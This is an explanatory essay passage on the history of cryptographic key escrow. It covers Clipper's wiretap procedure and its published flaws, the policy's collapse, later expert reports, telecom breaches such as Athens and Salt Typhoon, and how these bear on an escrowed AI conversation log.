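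Clipper's two escrow agents controlled access to the content of a call, but police could read the chip's identifier from the field with the family key alone. An escrow of names in an AI log would instead protect the user's identity. In the hospital example, the provider can already read the conversation, and the split key is needed only to learn who the user is.

### One wiretap from court order to decrypted call

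Suppose federal investigators have a court order to tap a suspected drug smuggler's telephone. They take it to the telephone company, which sends the calls over a leased line to a monitoring site. When the investigators suspect encryption, they connect the line to a Key Escrow Decrypt Processor, a personal computer with a special circuit board that starts only with a physical key. Two more officials, who keep the family key, each insert a disk with half of it. The computer removes the outer layer of the access fields and displays the identifiers of the two chips on the call.

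The investigators now need the unit key of the suspect's chip. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994) set out what they had to send to each escrow agent. This was a certification that:

- identified the agency conducting the wiretap and the person certifying it;
- confirmed that the agency had the necessary legal authorisation;
- gave the date on which that authorisation ended;
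- identified its source, for example by docket number;
- confirmed that the calls used escrowed encryption;
- gave the identifier of the chip;
- gave the serial number of the computer that would decrypt the calls.

At each escrow agent, two officers open a double-locked safe and copy the encrypted share for that chip to a new disk. They carry it to the monitoring site, along with the disk that holds their key number. The four officers check that the computer's serial number matches the certification, then load their disks and type in the date the wiretap must end.

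The computer combines the two key numbers, decrypts the two shares and applies exclusive-or to them to get the unit key. It uses the unit key to decrypt the session key from the access field, then uses the session key to decrypt the call. The suspect's unit key is enough to decrypt both sides of the conversation because both telephones use the same session key. NIST had added the requirement for a shared session key after a commenter asked about access to both sides. Once investigators have the unit key, they can also decrypt calls they recorded while waiting for the shares and follow new calls almost as they happen.

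When the surveillance ends, an investigator commands the computer to erase the unit key, and a confirmation goes to both escrow agents. If it doesn't arrive in time, the agents report this to the Department of Justice. A later version of the system was to send the shares electronically and erase the key automatically. Its designers wanted police to be able to decrypt calls within two hours of presenting a valid certification.

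As of June 1994, police had only one prototype of the decryption computer, and the agents had not yet released any shares for a real case. Denning and Smid's account is therefore evidence only of how officials meant the procedure to work.

### What the machinery enforced and what depended on rules

The escrow agents had little to decide. The procedures stated that they "shall release" their shares once they received the certification, which did not have to include the court order, the suspect's name or the suspected crime. Under the White House's outline of April 1993, police would have taken the order itself to the agents, but the final rules required only a docket number or a similar reference. The agents could check that the form was complete, but they had no role in judging whether the wiretap was justified. The design relied on the court having done that.

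As a second check, Reno promised that in every case a government lawyer involved in the investigation would assure the escrow agents that the wiretap was valid. But when a federal investigative agency supplied the certification, the lawyer's written confirmation could follow "as soon thereafter as practicable", so the escrow agents might already have released both shares. The rules for foreign intelligence wiretaps had a similar gap. The rules for state cases were stricter on this point because the principal prosecutor had to submit the request personally.

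For federal wiretaps, the Department of Justice had to verify afterwards that an authorisation existed and that the agency could no longer decrypt calls. For state wiretaps, it could make the same inquiries but did not have to. The department also sponsored the system and included the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the first law enforcement user. If officials broke the procedures for releasing escrowed keys, a defendant could not use that to have lawfully acquired wiretap evidence excluded. Wiretap law still applied, but the escrow rules gave people under surveillance no additional rights.

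Once the keys existed, some safeguards did not depend on anyone's good behaviour. Disks stolen from one agent, or sold by a corrupt officer, would have held an encrypted share that was useless without material from the other agent. The double encryption of the access field kept outsiders from reading the session key, and the chip's construction made its keys expensive to extract.

Only administrative procedures tied the release of a key to a legal wiretap. The two shares produced the same unit key whether the certification was true or false. The safes and sealed packages made secret misuse harder by requiring several people to take part. Logs recorded each release, and Denning and Smid considered them a strong deterrent but acknowledged that they could reveal misuse only afterwards.

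The time limit was also weak. A chip's unit key never changed, so anyone who kept a copy could decrypt every later call from that chip and any earlier call that someone had recorded. An industry group raised this with NIST, which replied that the first design had no technical controls to prevent it but that future designs could include them. Micali had already published a method of limiting access to chosen dates. In Clipper's first version, the officers typed the end date into the computer, but an investigator still had to give the command to erase the key.

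### The government's case

Officials argued that encryption would soon defeat wiretaps, which they considered essential against organised crime, drug trafficking, corruption and terrorism. Police had rarely met encrypted calls until then because the equipment was expensive and hard to use, but NIST pointed out that cheaper products were now on sale. The White House argued in its *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) that the technology protecting business secrets and personal privacy could also serve terrorists and drug dealers.

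The government wanted to offer the public strong encryption without losing the ability to listen in, and the White House maintained that escrow could balance these aims. It rejected both an outright ban and the idea that every American had a right to unbreakable commercial encryption. Clipper's users would be better protected against business rivals and other eavesdroppers than they were with DES. Police would gain no new legal powers, because they would need the same authorisation as for any other wiretap. The government also promised not to hide from the public that police could obtain the keys.

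This is a reasonable argument for someone who trusts the government to follow its own wiretap law and worries mainly about other eavesdroppers. It is much weaker for someone who fears unlawful surveillance by the government, since both escrow agents were part of the government. When commenters objected that the government could not be an independent key holder, NIST answered that the standard's technical benefits did not depend on who the agents were. That is true of Skipjack's strength, but the value of splitting a key depends on who holds the shares.

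Twenty individuals and an industry group also objected that criminals were unlikely to use the chip. NIST replied that the administration had chosen to encourage widespread use of escrow devices, to make strong encryption broadly available and affordable. Denning and Smid accepted that people intent on avoiding government access could encrypt their calls another way. The design was meant to stop such people from using a doctored device to talk to ordinary Clipper owners, which would matter only if there were many such owners.

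To create that market, the government planned to buy several thousand devices and eased the export of escrowed products. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. In April 1993 the White House left open whether it would restrict other strong encryption if no technological solution like Clipper could be found. By February 1994 the administration had announced that it would not propose any law to limit the use of encryption, so it would have to persuade buyers who were free to choose a product without escrow.

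## 1994–1996: why the Clipper chip failed

The government persuaded few buyers to choose Clipper. AT&T, the only company to build a full product around the chip, gave up within two years. Meanwhile, researchers found ways to use the chip's cipher while denying police the key to the conversation. None of their attacks recovered an escrow agent's share, or needed to, because they made the shares useless.

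### A checksum with 65,536 possible values

The receiving chip relied on a 16-bit checksum to recognise a false access field. The NSA gave Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, the hardware he needed to test this check. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls coming home from a visit to the agency with samples of a new plug-in card for encrypting email and files, and with permission to publish his results. The card contained Capstone, a chip related to Clipper that used the same escrow mechanism.

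Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, found that the checksum caught obvious attempts to cheat. The card rejected a field left over from an earlier session key and a field with a single changed bit. But the checksum is only 16 bits long. If someone sends a random string instead of a real field, the receiving chip decrypts it with the family key and gets more random bits. About once in 65,536 tries, those bits include the right checksum, and the chip accepts the field even though the parts that should contain the identifier and the session key are meaningless. Police who intercept the message then have no real chip number to take to the escrow agents.

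A sender could find such a string by trial and error, because the sender's own chip performs the same check. With the card attached to a Sun workstation, each try took about 38 milliseconds, so a search would take about 42 minutes on average. Sixty cards in parallel would need less than 45 seconds. Blaze built a file-storage program that used the method. Apart from the delay, it worked just like one that followed the rules.

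The delay made the method impractical for telephone calls. Callers could not do the search in advance because the two telephones agreed on a new session key for each call. Blaze also described faster methods that left out the field, but these worked only if both parties had modified their equipment. None of the methods exposed messages to an eavesdropper.

A longer checksum would have solved this problem. At the same speed, one card would need about five years to get past 32 bits. NIST (1994) explained in a fact sheet why the designers settled for 16. Industry engineers at first opposed any checksum, because a field that had to arrive without errors could make the equipment hard to use. They eventually accepted one, provided the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key took up 80 of these and the identifier 32, which the designers had increased from 25 so that several manufacturers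 could number their chips. That left 16 for the checksum.

Blaze suggested a way to fit 32 bits into the same space. The field would carry only 64 bits of the session key, and police would find the other 16 by trial, which would take perhaps a few seconds per wiretap. Another option was for a chip to shut down after receiving too many false fields, but an attacker could then disable someone's telephone by sending it false ones.

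According to NIST, the designers had fully understood the weakness and considered 16 bits adequate for telephone calls, and the NSA was already adding safeguards to the production cards. In its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, NIST argued that people who wanted to avoid police access would choose a simpler method, such as using a device without escrow or adding a second layer of encryption. This was a fair point about Blaze's method, but in making it NIST conceded that the system was even easier to evade than Blaze had shown.

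Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, later complained that the media had distorted this history. In a passage quoted in *A history of backdoors* (2015), he pointed out that nothing in Blaze's paper questioned the security the chip offered its users. Blaze had said the same in 1994. But the chip also had to guarantee police access, and it failed to do so.

### Borrowing an innocent person's field

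The checksum tied the access field to a session key but not to the chip encrypting the conversation, and making the checksum longer would not have fixed this. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, a 1995 conference paper, Frankel and Yung described a test in which they replaced the access field from one real Clipper chip with one from another that had the same session key. The message still decrypted normally.

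In some systems, a criminal who had had an encrypted conversation with an honest user could therefore reuse that user's field when talking to somebody else. Police would read the honest user's identifier and request that user's unit key. Both escrow agents would expose an innocent person's calls even though they had followed their procedures correctly. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* adds that a guilty person could claim to be the victim of such a trick, and that the mere possibility of this defence undermined the scheme.

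The attack was harder when both telephones contributed to the session key, as AT&T's did, because both people on the criminal call then had to cooperate. But two cooperating users could also each send a field made for a different session key. The fields would look genuine, but police who obtained the unit keys would recover the wrong session key. This method worked in real time and with a checksum of any length. Frankel and Yung suggested making the session key depend on the identities of both chips, which would have stopped users from borrowing fields. Stopping two cooperating users would have required the chips to authenticate the messages themselves.

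In an escrowed AI log, the equivalent of a borrowed field would be a name attached to the wrong conversation. Key holders would reveal that name even if they followed every rule.

Escrow could expose bystanders even when everyone used the equipment as intended. *It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin, 1996), a law professor's account of the policy, explains how the email card could do this. The two telephones on a Clipper call shared a session key, but the sender's card alone generated the key for an email. So to read the messages a suspect received, police might need the unit key of everyone who had written to the suspect, and each of those keys would also decrypt the rest of that person's outgoing email.

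### Two agents under one president

In February 1993, two months before the public announcement, FBI director William Sessions sent the National Security Council a briefing on the plan. Sessions (1993) proposed that two "disinterested and trustworthy" bodies outside law enforcement hold the shares, and one passage allowed for private organisations. He wrote that the procedures had to be flawless and "must also create a strong perception" that they were.

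The administration then chose two agencies under the same president. The split therefore protected users against a thief or a corrupt official in one agency, but much less against a decision from the White House.

No law set the rules for releasing keys. Congress had not authorised the escrow system, and the administration issued its rules without the usual public consultation, calling them procedural. Froomkin points out that the administration could therefore change them at any time, perhaps without telling the public. The victim of an illegal wiretap could sue whoever had carried it out, but seemed to have no remedy against the escrow agents, even if they had been negligent or had broken their own procedures.

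Officials also contradicted one another about whether the policy would stay voluntary. Soon after the White House said it had no plans to restrict encryption within the country, the FBI's next director, Louis Freeh, said the policy would have to change if, in five years, the bureau could not decipher anything it intercepted. Anyone deciding whether to trust the system had to consider what later officials might do with it.

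### A review of one component

The secrecy of the cipher, Skipjack, made trust even harder, and the government responded with an outside review. NIST invited eleven experts, and six declined. One of the five who accepted, David Maher, worked at AT&T and continued working on the chip's use in the company's telephone device during the review.

The group first met on 21 June 1993 and issued its report on 28 July. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) acknowledged that they did not have time for an evaluation as large as the NSA's. They therefore concentrated on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran their own tests to check whether its output looked random, whether certain keys were weak, and whether it resisted differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes in a message affect the ciphertext.

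The reviewers found no significant risk that Skipjack could be broken by a shortcut, and they estimated that it would be safe for 30 to 40 years against an attacker who tried every key. Its key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, so if the cost of computing halved every eighteen months, trying every Skipjack key would cost as much in 36 years as trying every DES key did in 1993.

The reviewers also concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping it secret. Secrecy protected the escrow system and the NSA's design techniques. The government was therefore asking users to accept a cipher they could not inspect, largely for the benefit of the police and the intelligence agencies.

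Outsiders began analysing Skipjack as soon as the NSA published it in June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) summarised their first week of work in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*. They had broken a version that left out just three of the cipher's 320 exclusive-or operations. They had not broken the full cipher, but a week of open study had shown how much its strength depended on small details.

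The interim report covered only the cipher. NSA staff had also briefed the reviewers on the access field and how keys were generated, and the reviewers recognised that users' security depended on these too. The reviewers left both topics for a final report, which, according to Froomkin, never appeared. The weaknesses that Blaze, Frankel and Yung found were all in the part that the published review did not assess.

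### Telephones that stayed in their boxes

The telephone device that AT&T announced in 1992 encrypted calls with DES and had no key escrow. The government feared that criminals would buy it and intervened. AT&T agreed to switch to Clipper and recalled the DES version, and the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices. Sessions's briefing proposed buying 9,000 of them for about $9 million, paid for mainly from a fund of assets seized from criminals. The price of about $1,000 each was half that of the secure telephones the FBI was already using.

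The FBI bought 9,000 of AT&T's Clipper devices, but hardly anyone else bought them. Blaze writes in a photograph caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that the government was the only major customer and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years. AT&T later offered a model that could also use unescrowed ciphers in calls to certain other devices. Froomkin cites a January 1995 *Wall Street Journal* report that AT&T was abandoning the chip, and Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* describes the chip as defunct by 1996.

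The public comments on the draft standard had given some warning, with about 300 letters opposing it and two supporting it. The writers were not a representative sample, but they included some of the engineers and companies whose support the plan needed.

The police's main targets had especially little reason to buy the chip, because programs such as Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) encrypted email strongly without escrow. Frankel and Yung warned that even if criminals did buy it, cheap chips would let them switch between many devices, and police would have to ask both escrow agents for another key each time.

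An escrowed AI log would have a similar gap, because people could avoid it by running a downloadable model on their own computer, which leaves no record with a provider.

Foreign customers had an obvious objection to equipment whose messages the US government could decrypt. American software companies sold much of their work abroad and were reluctant to maintain separate versions for home and export. Export licences therefore gave the government considerable influence over them. It generally refused licences for message encryption with keys longer than 40 bits. In a 1996 paper that Froomkin cites, seven cryptographers, including Blaze, calculated that a $10,000 computer could find a 40-bit key in twelve minutes on average. Companies wanted to export stronger encryption, and the government began to offer permission in return for escrow.

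### Private escrow agents, 1994–1996

In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore suggested that private organisations might hold the keys. Walker, Lipner and colleagues (1995), in *Commercial key escrow*, argued that escrow appealed to people and companies that feared losing their keys, and that one system could serve both them and the government. A company needs a spare key if its accountant encrypts the books and then leaves. But the police wanted to listen to telephone calls, and a company has little reason to keep the key to a call that has ended.

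The government's 1995 plan let companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits if approved escrow agents held copies of the keys. Companies could not publish the source code, so outside experts could not check it properly. The software also had to stop working if anyone altered it, prevent users from encrypting a message more than once, and block communication with products that had no escrow. Each escrow agent needed an employee with a government security clearance. At a NIST meeting in December 1995, most of the businesses that wanted to export security products said the rules would not let them sell anything commercially viable.

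Froomkin noticed that the 64-bit limit made little sense if escrow worked, because a government that could obtain any key on request should not care about key length. Officials replied that they wanted to proceed carefully because they were not certain that parts of the system, such as the tamper-proof software, would work.

In May 1996, the administration drafted a third plan, which tied escrow to online commerce. Buyers and sellers on the internet need certificates, which confirm that a public key belongs to a particular person or company. The plan proposed a national certificate system that would admit users only if they had put their decryption keys in escrow. It exempted keys for digital signatures, since anyone with a copy could forge the owner's signature. But with RSA, the most popular public-key method, the same key could both sign and decrypt, so the exemption would give users an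 easy way around escrow, and removing it would cast doubt on signatures.

That same month a committee of the National Academies advised against promoting escrow aggressively to the private sector. According to Froomkin, its reasons were that nobody knew enough about running escrow on a large scale, users could easily get around it, the technology was changing quickly, and the market might not accept it. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had clearance to see the secret evidence that officials had sometimes claimed would persuade critics, and those thirteen concluded that the country could debate the policy without it.

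The administration still went ahead. In October 1996 it proposed to let companies export 56-bit DES for up to two years if they promised to develop products with escrow, which it now called "key recovery". Licences would last six months at a time and depend on progress. Froomkin doubted that export law allowed the government to base permission to export one product on a company's plans for another. In 1997 a group of cryptographers and security specialists published a broader case against such systems. Blaze recounts that by the end of the decade the government had relaxed the export rules for mass-market products and given up on escrow.

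### Weighing the explanations

*A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of why the policy collapsed, lists four factors from earlier research: the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, court challenges to the export rules, disagreement within the US government, and industry's fear of losing foreign sales. It finds that earlier writers did little to assess how much each mattered. Their importance probably differed between the chip, which had failed by 1996, and the wider policy, which lasted several years longer.

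The technical flaw explains little about the chip's sales. The telephone failed even though Blaze's search took too long to be useful on it. The Capstone card, on which the search was practical, did better. The Defense Department adopted the card for its messaging system, and by 1996 the NSA had invited bids for more than 750,000 of them. The NSA had said that it would strengthen the production version, but the more important difference was probably that the military could require its staff to use the card. Blaze's findings did embarrass the government when they made the front page of the *New York Times*, and Blaze thinks they may have hastened the chip's end.

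Distrust better explains the public's reaction, but it hardly explains why government offices left their own devices in boxes. Price, inconvenience or a lack of need seems more likely in their case. Nobody can say how well the same telephone would have sold without escrow, because AT&T withdrew the DES version before demand for it became clear.

In the 2011 retrospective, Blaze argues that a sounder escrow mechanism would not have saved Clipper. A growing database of users' keys would have attracted spies and criminals. The chip also required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free, and Blaze believes that buyers would have rejected it even if the government had solved the problems of trust and technology. Blaze was a participant and an opponent, but the argument about hardware fits the sales record well.

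Export politics matters more to the later plans, which depended on companies' need for licences. Pednekar-Magal and Shields, in a 2003 study quoted in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, argue that the White House knew Congress would have ended Clipper through a bill to free encryption if the administration had not withdrawn the chip. The bill may have put pressure on the escrow policy, but it was first introduced in 1996, too late to explain why AT&T dropped the chip.

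Blaze also asked whether the defeat of escrow had hurt the police much. In the latest official figures available in 2011, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Blaze argued that this was because they could usually find the readable text, or the key, on a computer. The figures cover only wiretaps, however, and predate smartphones that encrypt their contents by default.

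## 1997–2026: expert studies of lawful access and breaches of working systems

Blaze was also one of eleven people who wrote *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), which made the case against escrow. The paper examined what any system would need in order to meet the demands governments were making, rather than analysing a particular chip or product.

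The police wanted products all over the world to let them read data without the user's knowledge. They wanted keys within two hours, day or night (a British proposal that year set the limit at one hour), and access to calls and messages as well as stored files. Somebody would therefore have to protect a highly sensitive key, or a large collection of keys, for years and still be able to provide access at short notice.

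### The case against key recovery

A recovery key opens a second route to the data, outside the user's control. When a company recovers one of its own keys, the employee usually knows, and a supervisor who knows the staff can question an odd request. Secret recovery by a distant agent removes what the report calls "the vigilance of the most concerned party".

The keys would also be worth stealing. A thief who broke into a recovery agent might be able to decrypt everything its customers had stored, not just the data on one person's computer. Each encrypted file would have to indicate where its recovery key was, which would help thieves find the agent.

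Abelson and colleagues accepted that splitting keys could reduce this risk, but splitting a key in half would at least double the agents' costs, because half a key is not necessarily cheaper to store than a whole one. The police deadline would also require a fast system for collecting the parts, and both that system and the reassembled key would be new points of attack. Threshold decryption, by then eight years old, avoids reassembling the key, but it still needs a way to ask the holders for help. An attacker could therefore send three of them a convincing request instead of stealing their shares.

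The people running the system might abuse it themselves, for money, out of conviction or under blackmail. A whole institution could also abuse it. The report's example is a national police force that uses its access to help its own country's companies. Splitting the key gives little protection against this if one government controls all the holders, as with Clipper.

Escrow of communications also removes forward secrecy. Two telephones can agree on a key for a single call and destroy it when the call ends. Nobody can then decrypt a recording of the call, even by stealing the keys to later ones. Escrow requires somebody to keep the means of decrypting the call, so a theft years later can still expose it.

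The report's longest argument is about scale. It counted over 800 encryption products worldwide and more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone, and it expected about 100 million internet users by 2000. For each request, a recovery agent would have to:

- confirm the identity of the officer;
- authenticate the court order;
- match the order to the right user and data;
- check the dates it covered;
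- recover the key or the data;
- put the result in the required format;
- send it securely;
- keep a record of what it had done.

A criminal who stole an officer's digital signature key could forge requests for many other keys. An agent with two hours to respond might not have time to resolve doubts about a request.

All this could cost many billions of dollars worldwide. Agents would need trusted staff around the clock, and manufacturers would have to redesign their products. Customers would have to keep track of their agent for years, since it might go bankrupt or be bought by a competitor while it could still decrypt their data.

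The report argued from the governments' demands and from experience of how often simpler systems turned out to have flaws. It did not measure how often such systems failed, because nobody had run one on the scale that governments wanted. It concluded that building a secure system of this size was "beyond the experience and current competency of the field". This is a strong argument against what governments wanted in 1997, but it is weaker against a proposal that drops one of the four demands. The report itself described a use for recovering the keys to stored data, and it listed secret sharing among the ways a company could do it.

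### What changed by 2015

By 2015 FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron were again asking for access to encrypted data. All eleven authors and four others wrote a second report, *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), which repeated the earlier objections and added several more.

Forward secrecy had become common, so a new access law would force companies to remove a protection that many people already had. Many services also used authenticated encryption, which uses one temporary key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. Anyone who received that key from an escrow agent could forge messages as well as read them.

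Conflicts between countries had been a side issue in 1997, but the second report suggested that they might be the greatest obstacle. German and French organisations might refuse to use a system that gave the US government access to their data. If a message went from the United States to China, both governments might want the key, and it was unclear whether one could act alone or both would have to agree. A threshold rule can allow for either arrangement, but both governments would still have to accept it.

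The report also explained that the rapid access police demanded would make it "impractical to store keys offline or split keys among multiple keyholders", which is how engineers would normally protect such valuable keys. Because this objection is to speed, it would mostly disappear if the five bodies in the hospital example could take a week over each request.

"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) also covers systems that give police direct access to readable data. It cites the case of Chinese agents who broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which of their own people the Americans were watching. The paper is less pessimistic about stored data that belongs to a company. Many firms already escrow the keys to their employees' laptops, so an investigator can serve a notice on a bank's chief executive and get a suspected trader's files. This works tolerably well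 within one company or one well-regulated industry, but the paper doubts that it could be extended to every device, service and legal system.

The objections therefore apply unevenly to a log in which only the user's name is in escrow:

| Objection | Which kinds of escrow it concerns | In an escrowed AI log |
|---|---|---|
| The keys are a valuable target | Any | Attackers may go after the shares or the system for requesting a name |
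| Insiders may abuse their access | Any | Three holders may collude, or the provider's staff may keep a copy of the name |
| The system is large and expensive | Any, but the cost grows with its reach | One provider is far simpler to cover than every encrypted product, though police from many countries may ask for names |
| Countries make conflicting demands | Any that crosses borders | Holders in different countries may receive incompatible orders |
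| Deadlines leave no time for checks | Any with a short deadline | The rules could allow more time |
| Stored keys destroy forward secrecy | Communications | The provider keeps the record anyway |
| A released key lets others forge messages | Communications | The holders need not release a key, but they can't tell whether the name is genuine |

One part of the forward secrecy problem does apply here. If the provider encrypts every name with the same public key for ten years, anyone who recovers the private key can read all the names. The 2015 report likewise noted that letting investigators look back over a year of data puts that year's data at risk. Changing the key every month, as Micali suggested for wiretaps, would limit the damage, as long as the holders destroyed their old shares.

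### Athens, 2004–2005

By 2015 the experts had evidence from working systems. The best-documented case is Vodafone Greece, which *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

The intruders attacked the telephone switches, the large computers that connect calls. Vodafone's supplier, Ericsson, sold its wiretapping software in two parts. One copied the calls inside the switch. The other let staff enter a court order and kept a list of authorised taps, which an auditor could compare with the taps that were running. A routine upgrade in early 2003 installed the first part, but Vodafone had not bought the second.

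In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, the intruders installed their own program in three switches, and later in a fourth. The program altered 29 blocks of the switch's software and sent a copy of each tapped call to one of several prepaid "shadow" phones. It also hid itself from the list of running programs. If an operator typed certain harmless commands followed by six spaces, the switch turned off its activity log and the alarm that should have reported that the log was off.

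The intruders' list of about 100 phones included those of the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, military officers, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. The tapping went on for about seven months and was discovered because an update to the rogue program in January 2005 blocked some text messages. Vodafone removed the program in March, which probably warned the intruders, and it later lost access logs and destroyed visitor books that might have identified them. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, nobody knew who was responsible.

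A split key would not have helped on this network, because there was no escrowed key to steal. Mobile phones encrypt the radio link to the nearest base station, but the calls then crossed Vodafone's own network in readable form. Requiring several officials to approve each tap would also have failed if the missing control software had enforced that rule, because the intruders started their taps without the software. If the phones had encrypted calls end to end, with the escrowed keys split among outside bodies, the switch could have copied only ciphertext.

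Italy had a larger case. According to the 2015 report by Abelson and colleagues, insiders at Telecom Italia seem to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including judges, politicians and journalists, between 1996 and 2006, apparently for money. Requiring outside approval for each tap might have stopped a few corrupt employees, if they had no other way to reach the calls.

### Salt Typhoon

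The most serious known breach of American lawful-access systems became public in October 2024. The hackers were a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, which works for China's Ministry of State Security, according to Nextgov's *FCC to vote on reversing telecom security rulemakings next month* (2025). Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the group breached at least nine major US carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. By August 2025 the FBI had concluded that the group had targeted more than 80 countries, and about 600 organisations had received warnings.

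In a joint statement with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) listed three kinds of compromised data: customers' call records; the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics; and some information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The call records affected the most people. A senior FBI official quoted in Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) believed that most of them were in the Washington area. The hackers read the messages and listened to the calls of a much smaller group, about 150 people according to press reports. The targets included the phones of Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's staff.

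People disagree about how far the wiretap systems were to blame. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), requires carriers to build their networks so that police can intercept calls. EPIC (2025), an American privacy organisation, wrote that the hackers succeeded by exploiting this system. In Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official confirmed that the hackers had reached the wiretap systems but said that these were not necessarily how they got in. At two of the companies, the hackers had explored other parts of the network first.

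The FBI relies on these wiretap systems, so it has a reason to defend them, but it also had the forensic evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (January 2025) noted that the government had not published the hackers' methods. On the available evidence, the wiretap systems were valuable targets, as the 1997 report had predicted, but it would be wrong to say they caused the whole breach.

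Ordinary security failures seem to have mattered at least as much. A Biden White House official told The Record that a single administrator account at one company had access to more than 100,000 routers. The remedy is to divide administrative power, which is also the idea behind threshold schemes, but here it has nothing to do with decryption keys.

A split key would have done little to protect the call records, because carriers need to read them for billing and other daily work. Nor would it have protected ordinary calls, which, as in Greece, cross the carrier's network unencrypted. It could have protected old court-order files if the carriers had encrypted them and given the key shares to outsiders. But the list of current targets would have remained readable somewhere, because a carrier has to know which lines it is tapping. An AI provider's billing table would be in the same position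 as the call records.

Another breach shows the risk to data after a lawful release. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on the network it uses to manage wiretaps. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) reports that the network held surveillance data and personal information about people under investigation. The government had not disclosed what the intruders took. Once three key holders have released a name to investigators, its safety depends on the investigators' computers, which the key holders cannot protect.

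Regulation has not clearly tightened since. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that the wiretap law also required carriers to secure their networks. Under new leadership, the FCC revoked the ruling by two votes to one. According to TechSpot, its chairman argued that the ruling had stretched the law beyond what Congress intended. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* describes a Senate bill of September 2026 that would create voluntary security standards for telecom companies.

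### Narrower proposals

Supporters of access reply that critics keep attacking the most ambitious version of the idea. The National Academies' 2018 study, *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*, took neither side. It proposed eight questions for judging any plan. They cover how well the plan would give investigators what they need and its effects on security, on privacy and human rights, and on business. They also cover who would pay, whether the plan fits existing law, how other countries would respond and who would oversee it. The study did not say how much weight each answer should have, so two people could agree on all eight answers and still disagree about the plan.

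In 2019 a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace tried to narrow the dispute. Its members included Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, and Susan Landau, who co-wrote the 2015 report. The group rejected as extreme both the view that people should stop looking for any safe form of access and the view that police cannot protect the public unless they can read everything. It suggested concentrating on data stored on mobile phones that police had already seized, and setting aside messages in transit. Being able to open one phone should not help anyone open another, and each use should leave a record for auditors. This approach avoids the problem of forward secrecy and much of the risk of mass surveillance. But the group did not endorse a design, and a government that gained access to phones could still ask for messages later.

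Three technical proposals from 2018 outlined narrower systems. Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, suggested that each phone keep a copy of its passcode, encrypted with the manufacturer's public key. Police with a warrant and the phone in hand would send this copy to the manufacturer to decrypt. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently freeze its contents, so the owner would know and nobody could tamper with the evidence.

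The main objection was that the manufacturer would need to use its most valuable key constantly, for police forces everywhere, and so could hardly keep it locked away. The cryptographer Eran Tromer also found a way to trick the process, in which an attacker copies the encrypted passcode from a victim's phone onto a doctored phone and lets the police seize the doctored phone. When the police type in the decrypted passcode, the phone transmits it to the attacker. As with Clipper's borrowed access fields, the procedure reveals the wrong person's secret even though everyone follows it.

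Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed making access deliberately slow. A phone would release its secret only through a physical connection, after the police had held it for a set time, such as three days, and with the manufacturer's authorisation for that particular phone. This would make secret searches difficult and mass searches impractical. The design depends on tamper-resistant parts inside every phone, and researchers and forensic companies have repeatedly bypassed such parts.

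Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed a scheme with no key holders, in which a government could recover a message only by solving a very expensive mathematical puzzle. They estimated an initial cost of between $100 million and several billion dollars, then between $1,000 and $1 million per message. The expense would force investigators to choose their cases carefully. But anyone with enough money, including a foreign government, could solve the puzzle without a warrant, and faster computers would gradually lower the price.

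An escrowed AI log is closer to these proposals than to Clipper, since the data is already stored and the key can be used for one record at a time. But Ozzie and Savage both relied on the limit to how many phones police can seize, and the log has no such safeguard. Nothing physical limits how many names three key holders could release in an afternoon, so any limit would have to come from the rules or the software they use.

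### Britain and the European Union

The dispute over jurisdiction has now arisen in practice. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to hand over data and generally forbids it to reveal that the notice exists. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts customers' online backups so that Apple can't read them. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain later that month and challenged the notice.

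The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. In April 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, refused this request and published the names of the parties. The reported notice covered users worldwide, and the US government objected. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the press reported a second notice, limited to British users.

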